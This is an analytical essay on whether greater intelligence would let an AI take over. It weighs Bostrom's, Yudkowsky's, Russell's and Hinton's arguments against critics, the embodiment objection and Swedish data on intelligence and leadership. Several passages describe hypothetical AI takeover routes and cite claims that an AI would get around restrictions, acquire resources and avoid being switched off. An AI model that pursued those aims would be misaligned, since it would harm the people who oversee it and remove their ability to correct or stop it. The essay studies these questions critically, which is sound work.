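# Would Greater Intelligence Let an AI Take Over? The Argument from Human Dominance and the Objection that AI Has No Body

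## The argument and its premises

The argument from human dominance is a common reason for thinking that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control. In its simplest form, the argument is that people are weaker than gorillas and slower than lions, but now largely determine what happens to both because people are more intelligent. A machine much more intelligent than people would therefore have roughly the same power over them as they have over other animals, and it would win a conflict with them. It might start without hands, money or allies, but it would find a way to get them, just as humans started without tools and eventually made steel and spacecraft.

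Critics answer that intelligence is not the same as power, and that human dominance has other causes. They add that a program without a body still depends on robots, infrastructure and human cooperation. This disagreement is about whether such a machine could take over, which is separate from the dispute over whether it would try to.

### Intelligence, power and takeover

Part of the problem is the meaning of "intelligence". In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) defines people and machines as intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives. This definition suits AI research, but it assumes most of the argument's conclusion. If intelligence is success in achieving objectives, a machine more intelligent than the whole of humanity would win a conflict with humanity more or less by definition. The question is then whether any amount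 of learning and reasoning would make a machine intelligent in that sense.

A narrower definition leaves the question open. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes general intelligence as common sense together with an effective ability to "learn, reason, and plan" across a wide range of natural and abstract domains. This report uses the term in that sense from here on. A person can have a great deal of general intelligence and still fail to get what she wants, because she is poor, ill or in prison.

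Bostrom defines superintelligence as a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). Jakub Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) reviews a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. According to Kraus, they describe superintelligence both as a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task and as one that is "smarter than humanity collectively". The second description is much harder to meet, because a system could outdo each living person at each task and still face some eight billion people who pool what they know and already own the factories. An argument that establishes only the first kind of superiority needs further support to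 reach a conclusion about humanity as a whole.

Power, by contrast, is the actual ability to change the world as one wishes, including through resources, position, allies and tools. A head of state of ordinary intelligence has more power than a brilliant prisoner.

A takeover occurs when an AI system, or a group of systems, gains control that humans can no longer reverse. It need not kill anyone. Gorillas, for example, still exist but have no say in their own future. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton speaks of takeover in this sense in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, where he considers that machines might "just take control away from us" and puts the odds at roughly 10 to 20 per cent. This is his personal estimate of the combined chance that such machines arrive, seek control and succeed. The writer Matthew Butterick takes a more contrarian position, but similarly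 argues in *Domination* that an AI that severely damaged politics, the economy or intellectual life would be a catastrophe even if everyone stayed physically healthy. Showing that no AI could kill every human would not show that none could take control, which requires less and is therefore more probable.

### How the argument developed

The comparison with animals is older than the electronic computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Russell quotes at length, a party opposed to machinery warns that people will come to rank as far below machines as "the beasts of the field" rank below people. Their opponents' one serious reply is that machines are merely extra limbs of the human body. The claim that AI is only a tool is a modern form of that reply.

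Alan Turing (1951) took up Butler's theme in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He thought that once machines could think at all, they would soon surpass human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, referring listeners to *Erewhon*. He explained how machines would become cleverer, but not how being cleverer would let them take control. In another broadcast that year he was more tentative, and allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he expected that humans, as a species, would still feel humbled.

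In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked under Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines might come to far exceed human intelligence. A machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Russell finds the idea plausible but points out that each round might bring a smaller improvement than the last, until the process petered out. Good's argument concerns how a superintelligence might arise and does not address what it could do to people who did not wish to obey it.

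Yudkowsky took up that second question in 2007 in MIRI's short essay *The Power of Intelligence*. He retells human evolution as an outside observer might have seen it. Five million years ago, the ruling predators had teeth and claws, and their prey had shells, horns and venom. Then came the "Squishy Things", with no armour, no claws and fingers too weak to break a tree. Their bodies could not produce the steel needed to cut stone or enough heat to melt metal. An observer reasoning from the materials at hand would have thought it absurd that such creatures could ever cause a nuclear explosion or alter DNA. Yudkowsky then asks the reader to explain again why an AI can do nothing interesting over the internet until a programmer builds it a robot body.

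He answers two similar objections in the same way. To those who say intelligence is no match for a gun, he replies that intelligent creatures had to invent guns. Others ask where an AI would get money, and he points out that the first humans had none either. Humans invented money, he says, and it exists because people continue to believe in it.

The essay is strongest against arguments from a failure of imagination. If nobody can describe a route to takeover, that doesn't show there is none. As Yudkowsky puts it, "A blank map does not correspond to a blank territory." But it doesn't follow that a route exists, or that a given agent will find it in time. The story includes only humanity's successes, so we can't infer a success rate from it, and even in the story those successes took millions of years. The Squishy Things also had fingers from the start, unlike an AI without a body. The example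 of money supports both sides. An AI would start in a working economy, an advantage early humans lacked, but money works only while other people accept it, and they could refuse to deal with the AI.

Most readers now meet the argument in the form Bostrom gave it. According to the summary in Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, "but we have cleverer brains." The fate of gorillas depends more on people than on gorillas, and humanity's fate would likewise come to depend on a machine superintelligence. Bostrom's first chapter adds that upright posture, opposable thumbs and "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" set people apart from the other great apes. The brain changes led to abstract thought, complex communication and a much better ability to accumulate information over generations. After the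 adoption of agriculture, denser populations produced and spread more ideas. If such a small difference in the brain had such large effects, a larger difference might have even larger effects.

Others who repeat Bostrom's version often omit two details. In his account, intelligence made human dominance possible, and language, accumulated knowledge and large numbers then did much to bring it about, so someone who attributes that dominance to culture can accept much of what he writes. He also notes that people are better placed than gorillas, who had no part in designing humans, because "we get to make the first move."

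Russell gave the comparison its usual name, the gorilla problem. Some ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have, in his words, "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." The problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains machines substantially more intelligent than themselves. Russell treats this as a problem to solve, not a settled outcome, and he acknowledges that the comparison achieves little by itself. If the bare possibility of a takeover were all there was to go on, he writes, the only plausible response would be to try to curtail AI research, and he thinks such a ban is unlikely and hard to enforce. So he turns to a more specific worry, that people will give machines the wrong objectives. When a person and a superintelligent machine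 have conflicting goals, he writes, then generally speaking "the machine gets what it wants and you don't." This is close to a truism if intelligence is defined by results, as Russell defines it, but on the narrower definition it is a substantial claim about the world, and he does not argue for it at that point.

Popular retellings shorten the causal story. The economist Edoardo Campanella wrote in the Taipei Times that humans developed "much bigger brains — leading to effective world domination", without describing any steps in between.

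Hinton, whom the press often calls the godfather of AI, argued from a generalisation rather than from the single case of human evolution. In May 2023, just after he left Google, he told CNN that there are "very few examples" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, as the local broadcaster KTVZ reported. He also expected AI to escape control because it will have learned manipulation from people and because, since it can program, it will "figure out ways of getting around restrictions we put on it." By August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he was citing a baby's control of its mother as the only available model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

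The generalisation is hard to test because the result depends on which cases count. Two readers of *The Guardian*, Rachel Withers and George Burt, disputed it in letters published together as *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025). Withers urged people to be realistic about how little they master, and Burt brought up slavery and political oppression. Burt's point is a serious one, because slaves were no less intelligent than their owners, and tyrants have ruled over cleverer subjects in every century. Such cases show that control within one species often depends on weapons, law and organisation, though a defender of Hinton can answer that the differences in intelligence between people are tiny beside the difference he has in mind. Hinton's one exception is a baby, which gets its way because its mother cares about it and would get nowhere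 in a contest with a mother who did not. The example shows that the weaker party can fare well when the stronger party has the right motives, but it gives no reason to think that the weaker party could win.

The most emphatic version is Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The titles of its first chapter and of the book's online supplement, *Humanity's Special Power*, refer to intelligence as what sets humans apart. Both texts discuss whether machines could become smarter than people and whether there is a practical ceiling on intelligence. If that ceiling lay just above the human level, the comparison with gorillas would fail, because AI could not surpass people by as much as people surpass gorillas. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would win a conflict because it could draw on science that people do not yet have, copy itself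 in minutes, and perhaps think thousands of times faster than a person, since chips switch far faster than neurons fire. They liken humanity's position in such a war to that of a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Where Bostrom had written that a superintelligence "could become very powerful", Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds one with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Their book therefore has more to prove than the earlier statements do, because it must show both that takeover would succeed and that it would end in extinction.

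### Four premises

These authors differ in confidence and emphasis, but most of what they write has a common structure of four claims.

1. Humans dominate other species because of their general intelligence.
2. What gave humans that advantage would give a much more intelligent AI a like advantage over humans.
3. The lack of a body, money or allies would not stop such an AI, because it would find a way to get them.
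4. So if its aims conflicted with human aims, it would prevail.

The first premise is a claim about the past that biologists and anthropologists can examine with evidence. The second is an argument by analogy, which is sound only if the first premise is true and machines and people are alike in the respects that mattered in human evolution. Turing's talk depends on neither premise, since he used the animal comparison only through his reference to Butler.

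The third premise, "finds a way", is that a sufficiently intelligent agent will obtain whatever means it lacks, even if nobody can describe in advance how. Among the works described here, Yudkowsky's essay is the fullest early defence of this premise, and Hinton's remark about getting around restrictions is a short version of it. A critic who shows that one route is blocked, such as stealing money, has not refuted the premise, because the AI might take another. Showing that more routes are blocked doesn't count against it either, unless its defenders name conditions under which an AI would fail. Testing the premise therefore requires looking for constraints that affect every route, such as the time that physical work takes or the need for human labour.

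The fourth premise is strictly the conclusion of the other three, but it serves as a premise in wider arguments that AI threatens human survival. Writers often pass over it quickly. The Brookings commentary, which is mostly sceptical that the danger is near, discusses Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make paper clips and comes to see people as an obstacle. It says the AI is much smarter than humans, "so it is likely to win that battle", using the word "so" in place of all three earlier premises. Defenders sometimes add a comparison with chess, where a weak player can foresee losing to a strong program without foreseeing its moves.

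### Being able and wanting

All four premises are about ability. This report assumes two further claims for the sake of argument: that someone builds an AI much more intelligent than people, and that its aims conflict with human aims.

Some sceptics reject the first. According to Campanella, the technology entrepreneur Erik Larson holds that human thought relies on a kind of intuitive inference that nobody can reduce to formal instructions or statistics, and that AI research is therefore unlikely to lead to superintelligence. If Larson is right, whether a superintelligence could take over is of no practical interest, but each of the four premises might still be true.

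The second assumption does not require an AI to have feelings or an ambition to rule. In Kraus's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the chess program Stockfish wants to win, meaning only that it defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits openings. Russell expects people to give machines mundane objectives, such as profit or user engagement, and expects conflict to arise because the objective omits something people care about. He adds that almost any objective gives a machine reason to avoid being switched off, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," and that most objectives give it reason to acquire money and computing power.

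That last point connects motive to the third premise. If Russell is right, an AI with almost any goal would try to gain resources, but this doesn't show that it would succeed, since many agents want money and never get it.

Opponents can also conflate the two questions. The Brookings commentary describes the common view that AI models are tools that do nothing until someone instructs them, and replies that developers can specify a task badly and a capable system may adopt dangerous subgoals while completing it. Both the view and the reply are about motive. Hinton's proposal that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts is also about motive, and it assumes that people will lose any contest of ability. Kraus, by contrast, lists how hard it is to give an AI the right aims and whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed as separate unsettled questions. On the second, he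 observes that "intelligence is not the same as power."

### Where the objections strike

The main objections fall on different parts of the argument, and two of the most familiar miss the four premises altogether.

| Objection | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| People dominate through cooperation and through knowledge built up over generations, more than through individual intelligence | Premise 1 |
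| People design, train and can prepare for an AI, as gorillas never could for humans | Premise 2 |
| Beyond some level, extra intelligence brings little extra advantage | Premise 2 |
| Much knowledge comes only from slow physical experiments, which thinking cannot replace | Premise 3 |
| An AI without a body depends on robots, infrastructure and people in order to act (the embodiment objection) | Premise 3 |
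| An AI that got rid of people would lose the workers who keep its power stations and chip factories running | Premise 3, for any takeover that removes people |
| Resources, position and numbers can defeat a cleverer opponent | The step from premise 2 to premise 4 |
| People, and other AI systems, would notice and resist | Premise 4 |
| AI is a tool with no aims of its own | The assumption that aims conflict |
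| Nobody can build a superintelligence | The assumption that one exists |

An objection to the first premise can succeed without ruling out a takeover. If people owe their dominance mainly to culture, the argument loses its historical support, but an AI that had absorbed all of human culture from its training data might be dangerous for that reason. An objection to the third premise could rule out a takeover, because an AI with no way to obtain the means to act could not take over, however humans came to dominate gorillas. If the AI could obtain those means, but only slowly, the objection would show that any takeover would be delayed, and the next step would be to estimate how long.

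Butterick fears an entity that could turn people into domesticated animals, and he sees no reason why it would have to be intelligent. He does not fear superior intelligence itself, since he meets entities that have it at work all the time. He expects that an AI that came to dominate humanity would be "brutally stupid", would use people as its instruments because they are plentiful and easy to manipulate, and would keep them content with benefits for a long time before anyone noticed harm. This is speculation, as he more or less admits. It also does not contradict the four premises, because they make great intelligence sufficient for takeover and he denies only that it is necessary. But if he is right, measuring a system's intelligence would be a poor way to judge how much control it could gain.

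## Is intelligence the same as power?

The argument from human dominance holds that AI will become more intelligent than people and that the more intelligent side wins. When both claims sound obvious, it is often only because "intelligent" means something different in each.

Russell's definition equates intelligence with success, which makes the second claim close to a truism but the first hard to prove. A perfect score in a law examination or a mathematics competition doesn't prove it, because achieving goals in the world also takes money, allies and the cooperation of strangers, which tests of reasoning don't measure. The only direct proof would be the AI getting its way against human opposition, which is what the argument was supposed to predict.

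If intelligence covers only learning, reasoning and planning, tests can support the claim that an AI is more intelligent than people, but the claim that greater intelligence brings power needs separate evidence. That evidence would have to show that skill at cognitive tasks leads to control over money, weapons and institutions, and how much skill is needed. An argument equivocates if it relies on test scores as evidence but uses Russell's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve one's objectives, in its conclusion. For example, someone might argue that a system is better at science than any scientist, that the more intelligent side always wins, and that the system would therefore defeat the scientists. This argument treats intelligence as cognitive skill in the first premise and as the ability to achieve objectives in the second.

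### Legg and Hutter's formula

The best-known mathematical definition of intelligence comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which proposes that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make this exact, the paper imagines an agent and an environment that take turns sending signals. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the money is the reward, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but different environments reward different things, so each environment in effect sets its own goal.

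The agent's intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is a single environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
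- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is a weight that halves with every extra bit, so that simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's "universal intelligence", is the weighted sum over all the environments.

Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, gets a very low score because it does well in one environment and badly in almost all others. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. Nobody can calculate the score exactly for any agent, since no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter therefore offer the measure as a definition rather than a test, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also calls it unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

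The formula seems to support the reading on which intelligence is success, since $V$ measures the reward an agent can expect, not how well it reasons. But the agent with the higher score wouldn't necessarily win a real conflict. In each environment in the sum, every agent starts from the same position and has the same available actions. Wealth, an army and confinement to a locked server are all features of the environment. The score therefore measures how well an agent would do from a given position, averaged over many positions, whereas an AI and humanity would enter a conflict from very different ones.

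Legg and Hutter's measure also averages performance over many environments, giving less weight to complicated ones such as the actual world. Suppose one environment needs a program three bits longer than another and so counts for one eighth as much. Agent A collects 0.9 of the possible reward in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complicated one, while agent B collects 0.6 and 0.9. If the complicated environment counts once and the simple one eight times, A scores 7.3 and B scores 5.7. A is more intelligent by this measure, but B is far more successful if both agents live in the complicated environment. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. If people scored lower, they would already be in charge of machines that are more intelligent by this measure.

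Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from success in a single case. In another example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note in the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth he shoots anyone who says it. A player who has learned the pattern dies, while a dim player who hasn't noticed it may say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent takes the actions most likely to succeed given what it knows. An agent with a very high score would be formidable in most situations, but it might or might not succeed in a particular one where it began with little and its opponents knew things it did not.

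### The critics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel encountered this equivocation after defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls being asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes the point and adds that, by that definition, Stalin "was the most intelligent person who ever lived." Legg and Hutter had similarly noted that if survival or the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

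A defender of the definition can answer the Stalin example by applying the definition's formula. Stalin's score would depend on how he would have done as a farmhand, a prisoner or a chess player as well as a dictator, and his control of the Soviet state would count as part of his environment. But once the definition no longer makes Stalin the most intelligent person, it no longer implies that the most intelligent agent ends up in control.

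Patel himself thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to collaborate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate. Patel thinks people misjudge this because games such as Go and Diplomacy reward strategic reasoning and leave out most of what makes people powerful. He accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. But companies now make AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and he sees little connection between skill at those tasks and power.

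That doubt is reasonable for a system that excels only at science and programming. It has less force against a superintelligence, which would also be better than people at persuasion, negotiation and judging whom to trust. A commenter on a forum copy of Patel's essay replied, roughly, that an AI with the right training data might combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people, in thousands of cooperating copies. Even so, such skills don't give the AI an office, a reputation or a government that people accept as legitimate. It would have to acquire these or do without them, and the "finds a way" premise depends on whether it could.

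Patel also thinks that intelligence benefits groups more than individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and thinks this more likely than a single AI outwitting the world. A reader commenting on *The mistake of conflating intelligence* was not reassured, because one AI can copy itself and become a group. If automated firms gained control and people could no longer get it back, that would also be a takeover, so Patel's account mainly changes the likely route to one and does little to rule it out.

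The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to treating AI as something like a separate species, as the comparison with gorillas does. They argue that power is what matters, and that human power comes more from the use of tools than from raw intelligence. If intelligence and power are separate, engineers can build a very capable system and still limit what it can do, for example by auditing it, monitoring it, and giving it only the access its task requires (the principle of least privilege).

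Yudkowsky's answer about guns also applies here, because somebody had to be intelligent enough to invent the tools. But the person who invents a tool is often not the person who holds it, and Narayanan and Kapoor need only the weaker claim that people can keep the important tools from an AI. Whether people can do this depends partly on how persuasive AI becomes, since an AI that can't get a tool itself might persuade someone to hand it over. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that some of the essay's predictions about persuasion and forecasting have already proved false or soon will. If the reply is right about persuasion, keeping tools from an AI is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

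The essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* offers terms that both sides of the dispute can use. It distinguishes intelligence from "keyholder" power, which a person has because other people have arranged the world to respond to them. For example, a billionaire's bank pays out on his signature, and a rightful king inherits the throne. In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining access that nobody granted, and the essay treats intelligence as a general ability to do this. Its author suspects that a sufficiently superior AI could make enormous jumps in power, but isn't sure that any individual has made a jump that large and fast since humans began allocating resources by privilege.

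Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's head of AI, wrote on social media that the main fallacy in the debate about AI and human survival is equating intelligence with dominance. He argued that a drive to dominate evolved in social species such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves, that orangutans are clever but lack it, and that engineers can build AI without it. If he is right, an AI would have no reason to attempt a takeover, but this doesn't settle whether it could succeed. His second argument, which does concern ability, is that the smartest humans do not dominate the rest. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are cleverer than they are, but the leaders still make the decisions.

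The staff example is hard to interpret because LeCun adds that most staff don't want to take their leader's place. A clever aide who doesn't want to be president is no evidence about whether she could become one, and dictators have often started out on someone else's staff. To test the claim about ability, we would need to look at clever people who tried to reach the top and failed.

In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a historical example of intelligence that did not bring power. During the Second World War, physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing and other mathematicians at Bletchley Park deciphered German messages. Their work helped win the war, but none of them gained significant political power. Instead,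 their work strengthened Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman, who were less brilliant but had no trouble staying in control.

Lee doesn't claim that any of these scientists wanted to rule, so his example has the same weakness as LeCun's, but his explanation of it is more useful. The physicists' ideas had little practical value until a government mobilised the resources to enrich uranium, and the codebreakers needed a state to intercept the messages. Both groups would have depended on those resources even if they had been disloyal. The example therefore supports the view that intelligence can greatly increase power, and that the increase can go to whoever already controls the necessary resources. Understanding AI contrasts this with chess, where the players start with equal forces and a small difference in skill can decide the game.

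### Ability and position in Sweden

Swedish military records are much better evidence of how strongly intelligence and position go together than anecdotes about presidents and physicists, because Sweden tested nearly all its young men at about 18, before their careers could have affected the results. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched these tests with company records for about 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom headed a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. Each man had a cognitive score from 1 to 9, based on a written test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed him and gave him a noncognitive score on the same scale, for qualities such as emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility.

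| Group | Number of men | Average cognitive score | Average noncognitive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men tested | 1,268,176 | 5.15 | 5.09 |
| Chief executives, assets under 100 million kronor | 21,937 | 6.02 | 6.14 |
| Chief executives, 100 million to 1 billion | 3,266 | 6.60 | 6.67 |
| Chief executives, 1 to 10 billion | 672 | 6.84 | 6.93 |
| Chief executives, over 10 billion (about 1.3 billion dollars) | 148 | 7.16 | 7.36 |
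| Lawyers | 6,192 | 6.66 | 6.13 |
| Engineers | 39,567 | 7.11 | 5.89 |
| Physicians | 9,384 | 7.49 | 6.37 |

Larger companies tend to have cleverer chief executives. The heads of the largest companies scored roughly one standard deviation above the average man in cognitive ability, equivalent to 15 points of IQ. Yet they were no cleverer than engineers as a group and less clever than physicians. Their noncognitive scores set them apart. The median head of a large company scored above 83 per cent of the population in cognitive ability and above 92 per cent in noncognitive ability. Fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability.

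Patel suggests that extreme power may correlate even less with abstract intelligence than with height, but Adams and colleagues found the reverse in Swedish business. They estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive, and gave noncognitive ability a weight of 58 per cent, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. In the same records, heirs who ran their family's firm, a clear example of keyholder power, had an average cognitive score of 5.73, compared with 6.29 for the heads of non-family firms.

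The same study partly separates ability from desire. About 18,000 men with a better combination of the three traits than the median head of a large company worked in corporate management, more than a hundred times the number of heads of large companies. Of these men, 3,610 were running smaller companies. Not all of the 18,000 wanted the top job, but they had chosen careers that could lead to it, so Adams and colleagues conclude that preferences alone can't explain why such men don't reach it. They describe the traits as apparently necessary but not sufficient for getting to the top.

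Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) combined the military tests with records of everyone who stood for the Swedish parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010. There were more than 200,000 candidates, about 50,000 of whom won a seat. Average cognitive scores rose at each step, from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, then mayors, then members of parliament. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84, which would correspond to IQs of about 110 and 113. Academic social scientists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, but their leadership scores were among the lowest of the professions compared.

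Family background accounts for only a minor part of this pattern. Privileged families might give their sons both better test results and better connections, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own siblings. The difference in cognitive scores was still 70 per cent as large as the difference between politicians and the general population.

Both studies have limits. The military tests cover only men, and Sweden is a stable democracy with well-run companies, where parties and boards may select for competence more than a revolutionary movement or a royal court would. No comparable records exist for people like Stalin. Within those limits, the evidence shows that intelligence is relevant to power but is not the main factor in who gets powerful positions.

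### Why the smartest do not rule

It may seem odd that intelligence could help people gain power while the most powerful people are only moderately cleverer than average. A simple calculation shows that this is what to expect. Suppose that everything that helps a person to the top, including ability, ambition, charm, family and luck, adds up to a selection score, and that the leaders are the 1 person in 10,000 with the highest scores. Suppose also that scores and cognitive ability both follow the usual bell curve, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. (A correlation of 0 would mean that ability gave no guide to the score, and a correlation of 1 that it determined the score completely.)

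If leaders are the 1 in 10,000 people with the highest selection scores, they all score at least 3.72 standard deviations above the mean, and their average is about 3.96. With a correlation of 0.3 between that score and intelligence, their average intelligence is 0.3 × 3.96, or about 1.2, standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ near 118. Roughly 12 per cent of the population has a higher IQ than that. A country of ten million adults would have a thousand leaders and more than a million people cleverer than the average leader.

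Other traits matter too, but intelligence still helps a great deal in this example. A person with an IQ of 145 has about a 1 in 640 chance of becoming a leader, compared with about 1 in 20,000 for a person with an IQ of 100. The person with the higher IQ is about thirty times as likely to lead, but will almost certainly never do so. A reader commenting on *The mistake of conflating intelligence* made the same point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and whether Trump would be more effective with ten more IQ points.

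The 0.3 correlation is an assumption, but it roughly fits the Swedish results. The 148 heads of large companies were about 1 in 8,600 of the men tested, and they scored about one standard deviation above average in cognitive ability. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, this implies a correlation between 0.25 and 0.3. LeCun is therefore right that the smartest people do not dominate the others, but that would be true even if intelligence made a real contribution to power.

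### Beyond the human range

A defender of the argument from human dominance could extend the same arithmetic to a superintelligence only by assuming that ability keeps adding to the selection score at the same rate, far above any level observed in people. If each standard deviation of ability adds 0.3 to the score, someone 12.4 standard deviations above the average, with an IQ of 286, would typically reach the leaders' threshold without any other advantage, and a superintelligence would seem to qualify easily. But the benefit of extra ability could level off long before that point. It also isn't clear what an IQ of 286 would mean, since IQ ranks people against other people. Legg and Hutter reject it as a measure for machines for that reason.

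With a correlation of 0.3, ability accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in selection scores (0.3 squared), and everything else accounts for 91 per cent. Every man in the Swedish records had a body, a legal identity and a life history that others could check, and each could sign contracts and stand for election. An AI might have none of these, which would put it far below any human candidate in some respects, although its speed and ability to copy itself would put it far above them in others. The Swedish data include no such candidates, so they can't show how these advantages and disadvantages would balance.

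Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they infer from the weak correlation among people that intelligence would matter little in a contest with a far more capable machine. A correlation depends on how much the people in the sample differ. If ability varied ten times as much as it does among humans, while everything else varied as before and each unit of ability helped as much as before, the correlation between ability and selection score would rise from 0.3 to about 0.95. Differences in ability would then account for nearly all the variation in scores. Nobody knows whether each unit would still help as much, but data from people of fairly similar intelligence can't show that it wouldn't.

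*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* points out that personal experience is no better a guide. Political leaders know from their careers how much depends on keyholder power, and they rarely see anyone overcome a lack of it by cleverness alone, so they may underestimate what a vastly more intelligent system could do. The rationalists, an online community that has produced much of the writing on AI risk, include many self-taught outsiders who may underestimate keyholder power because they have had little of it. The essay also notes that this kind of power hardly existed until humans created it. An AI would therefore have to get past passwords, property laws and border guards that the first humans never faced.

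## What made humans dominant

Almost everyone agrees that humans dominate other species and can solve problems that no gorilla could. The dispute over the first premise is about which human trait made them dominant. This matters because only a machine with that trait would have the same advantage.

### Three explanations and what they predict

One explanation is individual intelligence. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *The cognitive niche* (2016) summarises the psychologist Steven Pinker's version of it. Plants and animals have defences that change only as fast as they evolve, but people can reason their way past those defences within a lifetime, for instance by inventing a trap or a way to remove a poison. Pinker calls this way of living the "cognitive niche". He describes it as socially interdependent, but reasoning is the main part of his explanation.

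A rival explanation is cumulative culture, the build-up over generations of more knowledge and technique than any one person could invent. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that humans may be smarter than other creatures but argue that nobody is smart enough to acquire alone all the information needed to survive in any single habitat. Even the simplest foraging societies depend on many tools and detailed local knowledge, which people learn from one another. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, use the phrase "myth of the heroic brain" for the opposite view, that people are clever and creative because of the raw processing power of individual brains.

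Following custom can even be safer than relying on one's own reasoning. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long leaching and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who skips a tedious step will notice nothing wrong at first, but her family will end up worse off than neighbours who follow the custom without knowing why.

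The third explanation is the human body. People walk upright, which frees their hands, and they can grip precisely and throw hard and accurately. Hands also let people control fire, which dolphins cannot do despite their large brains. People used fire to cook food, keep predators away and, eventually, smelt metal.

| Explanation | Young children compared with apes | Clever adults stranded in a strange land | When dominance should appear |
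|---|---|---|---|
| Individual intelligence | Ahead on every kind of task | They work out how to live there | Fairly soon after large brains |
| Cumulative culture | Ahead mainly at learning from and communicating with others | They fail unless local people help | Late, as knowledge and population grow |
| The body | No clear prediction | They manage wherever hands, missiles and fire are enough | Fairly soon after hands, throwing and fire |

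The biggest problem with attributing human dominance to the body is timing. Earlier human species also had capable hands and eventually fire, but they never had nearly as much power as people have now. Human power has grown enormously since the Stone Age, while human anatomy has barely changed. Hands and fire seem to have been preconditions for this growth, but they don't explain why it happened when it did. They still matter for AI, because a program without a body lacks them.

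### Children and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested the intelligence and culture explanations against each other in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward while its container moved or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person had tried and failed to do.

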